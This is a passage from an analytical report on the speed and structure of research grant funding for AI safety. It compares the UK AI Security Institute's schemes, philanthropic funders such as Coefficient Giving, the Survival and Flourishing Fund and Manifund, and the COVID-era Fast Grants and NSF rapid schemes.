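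DARPA and NSF have since planned a joint scheme, AI Forge, with much shorter commitments. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, the scheme would launch in summer 2026 and offer universities $750,000 to $3m for projects of up to a year. Teams on one-year projects could easily choose the newest models to study, but an American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a university would need several awards in a row to support one student's training.

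## The UK AI Security Institute's grant funds

A funder can choose lasting questions more easily if it knows what the newest AI models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science department, has unusually direct knowledge of this because it tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI has also run three schemes that fund outside researchers. It planned to decide on grants within weeks, and some projects were to last only four to six months. But none of the schemes appears to have held a second round by late 2026, which makes short grants much riskier for the people who depend on them.

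| Scheme | Opened | Size of grants | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety grants | 2024 | Up to £200,000 | About £4m in the first phase | 20 projects |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5m | Closed on 1 August 2025 |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | £50,000 to £1m | £27m | 60 projects |

### What a testing body adds

The home page of the AI Security Institute's largest scheme, *The Alignment Project*, lists more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to the best models. The institute assigns one of these researchers to each shortlisted applicant as a research sponsor. The sponsor comments on the method, risks and budget before the award, and usually talks with the team every month afterwards.

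Sponsors also judge the short first-stage applications, but they take no part in the final decision. An independent panel assesses the full proposals, because AISI doesn't want sponsors to argue for projects they helped to write. At ARPA-E, by contrast, one director recommends projects, advises the teams and can end the work. AISI's arrangement is probably fairer, but the panel has to decide without some of what the sponsor has learned about the team.

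AISI's staff have used models that aren't yet public, so they may sometimes know before the applicants do that AI is about to overtake a project. It is unclear how far they can act on this. Their agreements with AI companies probably restrict what they can say, and a sponsor might find it awkward to steer a team away from an idea without giving the reason.

Grantees can get cloud computing and credits for using companies' models over the internet, but they aren't guaranteed access to unreleased models. Researchers who need to look inside a model usually have to use an open one, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap holds for other skills, these researchers start one to one and a half doublings behind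 the latest closed models at METR's recent rate, however quickly the funder decides.

The institute's closeness to AI companies also raises a question about its independence. It tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies help fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the total. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and AISI decides any restrictions on publication case by case. There is no public evidence that a company has influenced a decision, but a researcher who wants to expose a weakness in OpenAI's models might hesitate to apply.

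### The Challenge Fund's five months

The Challenge Fund was open to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world, for research on subjects such as preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human control. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page gives the steps:

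| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Eligibility check and shortlisting | 2 to 4 weeks after the first application |
| Full application, written with a sponsor | Typically 2 weeks |
| Funding decision | Within 4 weeks of the full application |
| First project meeting | Within 2 weeks of signing the agreement |

The first three steps take 8 to 10 weeks, about half of METR's recent doubling time. NSF's average wait is about three times as long. The Challenge Fund also assessed applications as they arrived, so researchers didn't have to wait for a deadline.

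It is hard to tell whether the institute kept to this timetable. After three months, its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported more than a hundred applications and several rule changes but named no winners.

The fund closed after 149 days, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's tender website. AISI had probably meant to keep it open for a year, since copies of the notice on two commercial websites, Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* and Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, point to a deadline around March 2026. The 3 July version of the official notice, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), already included the new closing date, so applicants had at least four weeks' warning.

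The official notice gives no reason for the closure. The money may have run out, since £5m would pay for only 25 grants of the maximum size, or 100 of the minimum. AISI may also have wanted to concentrate on the Alignment Project, which it launched two days before the Challenge Fund closed. It encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to apply there. Both explanations are guesses. Unlike at ARIA, nothing suggests that AI progress prompted the closure.

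### Working a month before being paid

AISI first intended to pay Challenge Fund teams only after they finished their projects. After three months of feedback, it switched to monthly payments in arrears to ease the strain on smaller organisations. Under this system, which the Alignment Project also uses, a team pays its own costs for a month, reports on its milestones, and then claims the money back.

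A six-month project with a £200,000 budget costs about £33,000 a month on average. If AISI pays a month after each month's work ends, the team needs about £67,000 of its own money before the first payment arrives. Under the original rule, it would have needed the full £200,000.

A university can usually cover such a gap, but a non-profit with three staff may not. AISI also rejects applicants whose finances look unstable, so a small team may need savings both to qualify and to start work. Two arrangements can partly help. AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, and independent researchers can work through a host organisation, which receives the money and takes on the risk.

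Because AISI pays in arrears, it can stop a project without having paid for future work. ARPA-E protects its teams better by setting aside the full budget at the start. It is unclear from AISI's published guidance whether missing a milestone delays a payment, or whether an honest report of the problem is enough. If a missed milestone could mean missing payroll, a small team would be wise to promise only what it was sure to deliver. Manso's model predicts this kind of caution when early failure is costly. AISI could avoid much of the problem by paying two months in advance and adjusting later payments to match actual spending. In the example above, that would put only about £67,000 at risk.

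### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. It began with £15m from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, private donors, AI companies and ARIA. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send an expression of interest. They had up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget.

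AISI planned to reply to applicants within a week. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so its staff may have had almost a million words to read that week. They shortlisted 101 proposals. The timetable gave those applicants about four weeks to write a full application with a sponsor, with decisions due between 5 and 19 November.

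The UK government publicly announced the grants on 20 February 2026, at the end of an AI summit in India. Its announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the total at £27m for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each.

| Period | Days | Doublings at 131 days each | Doublings at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline to planned decision | 56 to 70 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
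| First deadline to public announcement | 163 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Full-application deadline to public announcement | 128 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Launch to public announcement | 205 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Ministers announced the awards 163 days after the first deadline, but AISI may have told applicants the result well before then, so the time to award was probably shorter. Even 163 days is less than UKRI's median of 195 days for applicant-led calls. It is slightly longer than the 158 days NSF took to announce its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, and more than double what AISI had planned.

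Some of the delay may have been worthwhile, because the fund grew by £12m between its launch and the announcement as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. At the average grant size, the original £15m would have paid for 33 projects instead of 60. If AISI was waiting for the new partners to commit, it could still have approved the best 30 projects in November and the rest when the extra money arrived.

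The two-stage application worked well for most applicants. At most 7.5% received a grant, but about 700 unsuccessful applicants had written only a few pages. Of the 101 invited to write full proposals, 59% succeeded. Applicants who spend a month on a proposal with a sponsor's help should have odds about that good.

### Short projects and monthly calls

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for the scheme as a whole. At METR's recent rate, a four-month project spans about one doubling, and a two-year project spans between five and six. The wait for a decision matters more for short projects, since a team that waited 163 days for a four-month grant would wait longer than the research itself took.

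Hiring is also a problem. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants pointed out that starting within two weeks of the agreement left no time to recruit. AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetable or ask to start later. But if a six-month project includes three months of looking for a researcher, only half its time is left. The shortest grants therefore mainly suit teams that already have the right people.

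The spending rules favour established teams too. Grants can't pay for training, and they cover doctoral students only while they work on the project, not for a full four-year doctorate. Ord's argument about timing suggests that training new researchers is among the work most worth starting early, so a field that relied on these grants would need other funders to pay for that training.

AISI sets reporting duties according to a project's size and length. These duties usually include a monthly call with the sponsor and agreed measures of progress and spending. Every team also submits a final report.

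By the earlier review formula, monthly contact seems reasonable if it is cheap. Suppose a £450,000 project lasts a year, so it spends £37,500 a month, and AI has a 1 in 24 chance each month of overtaking it. If a call costs £1,000 in staff time, the best interval between calls is 1.1 months. If preparing a milestone report raises the cost of each review to £5,000, the best interval between reviews is 2.5 months. AISI could keep the monthly calls, ask for full reports every quarter, and require only a simple statement of costs for the monthly payments.

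The calls also take up the institute's time. ARPA-E's directors said they could each support about 20 projects. At that rate, 60 projects would occupy three people full time, and AISI would presumably have to take that time from its own research.

The termination terms mostly concern projects that fail or run late. A team that can't finish must tell AISI as soon as possible. After a formal review, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has "valid reasons". The agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

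AISI's published guidance doesn't cover projects that are on schedule but have been made pointless by a new AI model. A team in that position might keep quiet and finish the work, because it can't be sure that AISI would accept AI progress as a valid reason to stop. AISI could solve this by agreeing in advance to accept that reason and promising a few months' salary to teams that report the problem early.

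### Too early for results

The first grants are less than a year old, so there is little evidence of what they have achieved. If the six-month projects began in March 2026, they should have finished around September. Their final reports go to AISI, but its guidance doesn't commit it to publishing them. AISI has described the plans of three projects, which AI progress could affect in quite different ways.

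Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to govern AI systems. One of their questions is what a system should remember and forget about its users. A new AI model is unlikely to make that question obsolete, though it may help with the mathematics.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. They hope to make the outcome of training easier to predict. Their question should also remain relevant as AI capabilities change, but the answer will have to hold for much larger models than an academic team can usually train.

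The third project is more exposed to advances in AI capabilities. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AI companies keep releasing more capable systems, so developers may ignore a safer design if it falls too far behind. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, but it didn't explain in its awards announcement how it handled this case.

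### The second rounds that did not open

In February 2026, AISI said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still said so in March. By August, AISI said on the scheme's home page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason and published no new rules after the first round's.

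This undermines the case for short grants. A researcher may accept six months of funding if good work has a fair chance of leading to more, but teams that finished in autumn 2026 had no second round to enter. The clarification document allows teams to request additional money but doesn't guarantee that they will get it. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded had also been told they could revise their proposals and try again, but some of those proposals may be out of date by the time another round opens.

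The Systemic Safety grants were the institute's first scheme. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, published when the institute was called the AI Safety Institute, announced funding for research on risks that depend on the systems and infrastructure in which AI operates. Until then, the institute had focused on the models themselves. *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*, a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, describes seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting areas such as healthcare, finance and energy. The institute ran the scheme with the UK's engineering research council and Innovate UK, and had chosen 20 projects by mid-2025.

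The grant-listing website Granted lists the scheme's full budget as £8.5m, of which the first phase used about £4m. In March, Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* that AISI planned further rounds with larger awards. There is no sign that one has opened, and it is unclear what happened to the other £4.5m.

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120m for AISI to spend on research, technical standards and testing AI systems. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. The Treasury didn't mention outside grants or say how many years the money would cover. "Research" could include grants, and a tenth of the sum would pay for about 27 projects of average size. The same package includes a £25m challenge fund, but it is for AI and cybersecurity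 innovators. Unless AISI sets aside part of the £120m for grants, researchers whose funding ends in early 2027 will have to look for money elsewhere.

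## Philanthropic funds for AI safety

Private donors set their own rules, so they can often answer researchers sooner than a government department. They can also change those rules or close a fund at any time. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has professional staff who investigate proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on a part-time committee until its managers closed it in August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people award advances before its main round, and Manifund gives chosen experts a budget to spend as they see fit.

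Philanthropic funds for AI safety vary widely in size. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Coefficient gave $409m, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35m, Manifund $6m and the Long-Term Future Fund $1.2m.

| Funder | Promised time | Actual time | Grant size | Length and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical call | 2 weeks for a first reply, then about 2 months from full proposal to decision | Not published | $50,000 to $5m | 6 months to 2 years for a single project |
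| Long-Term Future Fund | No firm promise by 2023 | Median 29 days, 2022 to early 2023 | About $35,000 on average in 2022–23 | Included six-month stipends |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 6 to 8 months for the whole round | 161 days from deadline to results in 2026 | About $390,000 on average in 2025 | Mostly general support, with a new application each round |
| Manifund regranting | Under a week from an expert's recommendation to payment, when needed | No average published | Usually $5,000 to $50,000 | Early examples ran from five weeks to six months |

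### Coefficient Giving: faster decisions, longer promises

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest and promised to reply within two weeks. It said it could probably decide on small grants after some further information and a short video call. The foundation planned to spend about $40m over five months on anything from computing credits to new organisations. It warned that replies would slow after the April deadline because most of its staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

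The call helped raise the foundation's technical safety giving from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). To move faster, the foundation changed how it approved grants under the call, and later simplified approvals more widely. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case the foundation approved $10m for a new institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. Because that example was hand-picked, ordinary applicants can't use it to estimate how long they will wait.

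The foundation thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, but it hasn't shortened its commitments. It recently recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI. Long commitments can make sense for an organisation that tracks AI, because it can move on to each new model as it comes out.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's backlog

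The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in individuals, small projects and new groups. In 2020 it held three rounds and made 34 grants from 211 applications. It then began accepting applications at any time. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, for a total of $9.1m.

The fund's outgoing chair describes the strain on its managers in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Most of them had other jobs and gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. Under the old system they could set aside a busy period for each round, but under the new one they had hundreds of separate deadlines. The chair also had to assign applications and give a second opinion on most of them, which created a bottleneck.

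The median response time of 29 days was good, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which suggests that a few applicants waited much longer. A researcher deciding whether to turn down a job needs to know how long a slow answer takes, which a median doesn't show. The chair still believed that accepting applications at any time had made the fund more useful, because the fund found projects that other funders missed.

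To save time, the fund stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants, and it let some grantees stay out of its public database. The chair thought this was worthwhile because the fund could make more good grants, but it also left other funders with less evidence about which small grants had worked.

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers closed the fund partly because they had other work they considered more valuable and partly because of legal complications. Grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects took up disproportionate time at the charity that hosted the fund. Philanthropic funds are exempt from many of the rules that public funders follow, but they must still comply with charity law.

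EA Funds has replaced its old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, led by a full-time manager. In its launch post, the new fund declined to promise response times "before we can stand behind them". It now states a response time of six to eight weeks, though in November Manifund found a warning on the application form that replies were taking longer than usual.

### Advances before the main round

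The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. Software combines the estimates, giving more weight to the evaluators Tallinn trusts most, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds are slow. The fund tells applicants that a round takes six to eight months. In 2026 the main round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September, 161 days later. It had promised results in September, but the wait was about as long as the one for the Alignment Project's public announcement. An applicant to an earlier round reported waiting about five months.

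The Survival and Flourishing Fund may give teams that can't wait an advance, called a Speculation Grant. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 people with budgets averaging $500,000 can each approve an advance. They can in principle do so within a week, but the fund sets no deadline. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

The fund later subtracts the advance from the main award. If a team receives an advance of Y and the main round recommends a total of Z, the team gets a further

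max(0, Z − Y)

A team whose advance exceeds its recommended award therefore keeps the difference. In 2025, for example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received a $235,000 advance, but its recommended award was only $85,000. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), advances had already supplied $6.15m of the $34.33m the fund recommended, and the fund had paid only $0.59m more than the evaluators thought right.

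The people who approve advances have a reason to choose carefully, because the fund increases their budgets if the main round's evaluators value their grants highly. In the fund's example, someone with $200,000 awards $50,000 and ends up with a budget of $249,000. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards people for predicting what the evaluators will think a few months later, when the research may take years to prove useful.

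The fund usually evaluates only applications that have received an advance. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this figure makes advances look easier to get than they are. Some advances are also tiny compared with the final award. The research group Principles of Intelligence won $1,014,000 in 2025, of which the advance was $20,000.

A new platform called Lightcone Commons uses a similar process and hopes to run a round every month, with decisions in two to three weeks. Its first round closed on 23 August 2026, and it expected recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November at least one recipient had announced a grant, but the platform had published no results.

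### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several people a budget each and lets them choose the grants. Manifund (2025) offered its regrantors, most of them AI safety experts with other jobs, at least $100,000 each. A regrantor can approve a project alone, and Manifund can pay the recipient less than a week after the regrantor submits a recommendation. Before that, a researcher who doesn't know any regrantors may spend months trying to interest one.

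Manifund publishes each grant along with the regrantor's reasons for it. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 people, worth $5.1m in total, an average of about $15,000 per grant. A large foundation might spend almost as much staff time on a grant of that size as on one ten times larger.

Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, which began as a six-month project to study how neural networks develop during training. Regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient gave it $2m and $1.5m in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it would merge into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received $160m from Coefficient.

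Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) treats the first grant to Timaeus like an investor's stake and calculates that it grew 53-fold, to $7.6m, which would repay every regrant Manifund had made. This is weak evidence for regranting, because the calculation values research by how much money other funders later gave it, and Manifund picked the example while asking for donations. Timaeus might also have started without the regrantors. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) claims only that their money let Timaeus start months earlier, which is believable given how soon the next grant came.

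The sequence of grants to Timaeus gave funders the option to stop that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe. Each funder could look at what Timaeus had done with its last grant before giving it a larger one, and no funder had promised Timaeus a larger grant.

### Stopping by not renewing

These funders can end a small project without a formal process like ARPA-E's. When a six-month grant runs out, the funder can decline the next application without declaring the project a failure. Ending a three-year grant that early would require someone to decide to cancel it.

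Every renewal is therefore a review, so the earlier formula for review intervals also gives the best grant length. Very short grants make sense only when renewing them is cheap. Suppose a researcher receives the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $35,000 for six months, and AI has a 1 in 24 chance each month of overtaking the work. The best grant length is about five months if each renewal costs $3,000 in the researcher's and the fund's time, and about nine months if it costs $10,000.

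Slow decisions make renewal reviews almost worthless. If a decision takes 161 days, a team on a six-month grant would have to apply for its next grant about three weeks in to avoid a gap in funding. The funder would be judging much the same plan it had already approved, with hardly any results to go on.

Researchers also can't easily tell why a funder has turned them down. The project may have gone badly, advances in AI may have made it obsolete, or the fund may be short of money. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants it considered good enough to fund, because it was unsure how much money it would have (LTFF, 2023). Unexplained refusals probably push researchers towards projects that are less likely to fail, as Manso's model would predict. A funder could avoid this by telling grantees why it isn't renewing their grants, ideally a few months before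 the money ends.

### What short grants cost researchers

Each renewal adds to the risk that a researcher will lose their job. Assuming a good researcher has an 80% chance of renewal each time, someone on six-month grants has a 33% chance of still being funded after three years, compared with 64% on yearly grants. Even at a generous renewal rate, a team lead on six-month grants can't promise a new employee more than a few months' work.

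No survey seems to have measured these harms among AI safety grantees. The available accounts come mostly from funders describing their successes, so they probably leave out the people who gave up. Manifund reports that Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness, received $7,200 in 2023 to spend five weeks on research instead of job applications. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m. EA Funds warns that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a more secure job instead.

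Fundraising also takes time from teams that succeed at it. Timaeus won at least seven awards from three funders between August 2023 and the end of 2025. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls fundraising by non-profits "a slog". Some awards require more fundraising. In 2025, about 28% of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended was in matching pledges, which teams receive only if they raise money from other donors. Of the $1,014,000 it recommended for Principles of Intelligence, $994,000 was in matching pledges.

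Short applications reduce the burden of seeking grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started making grants on a large scale in 2026, has a 15-minute form for grants of up to $20,000 and takes five days on average to decide. But a researcher who lives on such grants still doesn't know where next year's salary will come from.

### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 many researchers learned that quickly promised grants can be unreliable. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It pioneered the regranting model, as Manifund acknowledges, and by the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132m. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would not be able to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

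People who had planned their work around those promises had to find other money or stop. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to try to recover some payments it made in the two years before it filed. Effective Ventures, which then hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to return about $27m to the FTX estate. A small research group that had already spent its grant on salaries could hardly have repaid it.

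The collapse also hurt applicants who had never dealt with FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund's former chair recalls that more people applied as money became scarcer, so each decision was harder and mattered more. At least one manager was too busy with the aftermath to do much else. One person who applied in April 2023 reported emailing the fund twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologised for missing the emails.

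If AI has a 1 in 24 chance each month of overtaking a project, deciding five months sooner saves about 19% of projects from being overtaken during the wait. By this rough calculation, a fast funder loses that advantage if there is a 19% chance that it won't pay a grant it has promised. The break-even point is probably lower in practice, because a broken promise also leaves grantees with rent and salaries to cover.

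Funders can break smaller promises without going bankrupt. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals for work on AI and forecasting. Eighteen days later, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned. On 3 October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation it had published three days earlier because it objected to the researcher's public statements. Its administrators also declined to go ahead with some grants that evaluators had recommended.

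A team can protect itself by raising money from several funders, but this helps less when the funders share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, also supplied $29m of the $63m that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. If Moskovitz changed priorities, both sources could shrink at once. Before relying on a grant to hire, a team should ask whether the funder already holds the money. A private fund could set aside each grant's full budget at the start, as ARPA-E does.

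### What a public funder can copy

A grant council could copy Coefficient's 300-word first stage and its single extra approval for ordinary grants. It could accept applications all year if it had full-time staff to read them. It could also publish its actual decision times, as BlueDot does, preferably including how long it takes for 90% of applicants to hear back.

A public funder would find it harder to pay advances, but it could offer every shortlisted team the same small payment and subtract it from the final award. This would treat applicants equally and let teams keep their staff while the panel decided. The funder would have to accept losing some money on teams the panel rejected, and explain this to its auditors beforehand.

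Regranting conflicts more directly with the duties of a public funder. Manifund wants regrantors to use their personal contacts to find people whom nobody else has noticed. A public funder normally has to advertise its grants, judge applicants by the same criteria and keep records an auditor can follow. British government rules make competition the default for grants and require approval for exceptions. Giving money to a promising acquaintance who never applied would break the spirit of those rules, even if an official could justify it.

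Some people who have worked in private funding share the concern. In a comment on the former chair's reflections, another former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund was sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision", especially after FTX collapsed.

Public funders can still use individual judgement within their duties. ARPA-E's directors, for example, can overrule their reviewers. A public version of regranting could give ten experts £200,000 each, cap each grant at £50,000, and require the experts to choose from an open list of applicants. They would publish their reasons, as Manifund's regrantors do, and leave any application from a friend or colleague to someone else. This would be slower than Manifund and would miss people who never thought of applying, but one expert could still approve a grant without waiting for a committee.

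## Fast Grants and other ways to decide sooner

Much of the evidence on quick funding decisions comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when research could go out of date while a funder was still considering it. In March 2021 the researcher Craig Wilen complained that the US National Institutes of Health took four months just to send an application to its reviewers. The reviewers were then reading COVID proposals written before the results of the large vaccine trials. *Research funding sentences to ponder* (2021), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the complaint and gives this slowness as the reason for Fast Grants.

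### Half an hour to apply, two days to decide

Cowen started Fast Grants in April 2020 with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley. They launched it about ten days after having the idea. Scientists could apply in under 30 minutes for grants of $10,000 to $500,000. The founders promised a decision within 48 hours and money a few days later.

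Some early Fast Grants applicants waited longer than 48 hours. According to *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours* (Piper, 2020), the first decisions took five days because the reviewers wanted to see what a typical application looked like. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) describes Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician who applied on 6 April, heard back on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. Later rounds took up to two weeks, while NIH tells applicants to expect a decision in 200 to 600 days.

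Fast Grants received about 4,000 applications in its first week and soon stopped taking more because it had run out of money. It eventually raised over $50m and made more than 260 grants from over 6,000 applications. About 4% of applicants received funding, and the average award was roughly $190,000.

Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford, led the twenty reviewers, who were mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories. Each application that won a grant had at least three reviewers, and Cowen made the final decisions. The reviewers didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. ARPA-E's directors favour the same kind of proposal.

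The founders of Fast Grants estimate in Future, an online magazine from the investment firm a16z, that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours in total. Across 6,000 applications, that works out to an average of four to eight minutes of combined reviewer time per application. A successful NIH application, by contrast, goes through three phases of review involving 10 to 20 scientists and officials.

Fast Grants needed so little reviewing partly because its entry rules were strict. Applicants had to run their own laboratory, already be working on COVID-19, and propose something that could help within six months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. Reviewers didn't need to ask whether an applicant could hire a team or find a laboratory. Recipients could move the money to any other COVID research. They had to publish their results openly and send a one-paragraph progress update each month.

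### What the recipients reported

In 2021 the founders surveyed the people they had funded. Of the respondents, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a Nature news story, reports 80 respondents and puts the second figure at 67%, a difference of about two people.

The survey is weak evidence of how much the grants achieved. The founders ran it, and recipients were judging their own grants for a funder they might want to approach again. The 80 respondents account for only about three in ten grants. If none of the other recipients would have said their work depended on the money, the share saying so would fall from 64% to about 20%. The founders also concede that most of the work might have been funded eventually.

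The survey also had no comparison group, although the founders could have drawn a good one from the more than 5,700 applications they turned down. Collison called the median application "super strong". A short email asking a few hundred rejected applicants whether they had done the work anyway, and how much later, would have been more informative than the survey, but nobody seems to have sent one.

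Fast Grants funded a Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. Its largest grant went to the TOGETHER trial, which found that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions among COVID-19 patients by up to 30%. Edward Mills, who co-led the trial, told Borthwick that no traditional source would have paid for it. The founders' best guess is that Fast Grants sped up some quite important work by perhaps six months, but they say it did not bring the vaccines forward.

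### Shallow review and famous names

Critics argued that reviewers with so little time would have to rely on vague signals of quality, such as a well-known name or university. Konermann replied that it was "very much rigorous peer review, it was just accelerated". That is hard to believe of most rejected applications, given how few minutes each can have received, though reviewers may have spent much longer on the strongest. Piper's better defence is that slow review has the same weakness. Above a certain standard, reviewers hardly agree on which proposals are best, so much of the extra time may be wasted.

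In response to the concern that Fast Grants favored famous names, its founders say that, unlike NIH, they gave no marks for an applicant's institution. A large share of the money still went to the top twenty institutions. The founders had expected scientists there to have plenty of funding already, and took this as a sign that even they were short of it. The result could equally be explained by reviewers from top universities preferring people like themselves. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing how many applications those institutions sent in. Mills praised Fast Grants for finding people with a record of high productivity and investing in them. An AI safety fund that did the same would miss many newcomers to a young field.

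In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that fast funding worked in the pandemic but oppose making it the new standard. They expect that change to harm transparency and fairness, and doubt that it would make science more creative or efficient. Their disagreement with Cowen is smaller than it sounds, because he wanted only 5 or 10% of grants, or perhaps somewhat more, to work this way.

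The economist Cochrane (2021) asks why public funders hadn't already adopted something similar. Giving away taxpayers' money always risks fraud, favouritism and waste, and officials are not obviously rewarded for useful, speedy research. Fast Grants' founders say they worried much more about missing important work than about looking silly. An official who has to explain a bad grant to a parliamentary committee will give more weight to the risk of looking silly.

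### NSF's staff decisions

NSF has had its own quick scheme for urgent research, called RAPID, since 1990, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). NSF staff decide on proposals themselves, though they can ask outside reviewers for an opinion, and awards go up to $200,000. A related scheme, EAGER, pays up to $300,000 for early tests of untried ideas.

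*How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that the National Science Foundation's two staff-reviewed schemes usually get money to researchers in under a month. By 14 May 2020, NSF had funded 435 COVID-related grants worth $61.3m, according to its *COVID-19 Response Funding Update* (2020). Over the whole year it made more than 800 such grants, worth $140m, almost all through these two schemes.

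NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May and NIH's in September, although NIH had been accepting proposals since February. Congress requires NIH to get outside peer review for most of its grants, while NSF may skip it for some. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* examined 1,108 NIH grants and found an average of 151 days between the announcement of a funding opportunity and the award, including the time applicants took to write. NIH also spent about ten times as much as NSF on the pandemic, so it had far more to process.

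It is unclear whether skipping outside review made NSF's choices worse. IFP points to successes such as the Johns Hopkins dashboard of COVID cases, but admits that examples can't settle the question. It also argues that a funder in a crisis should care about its few biggest successes, not the average project. This applies only partly to AI safety because, while a useless project wastes only its budget, a faulty safety test could do harm if a company relied on it to release a dangerous model.

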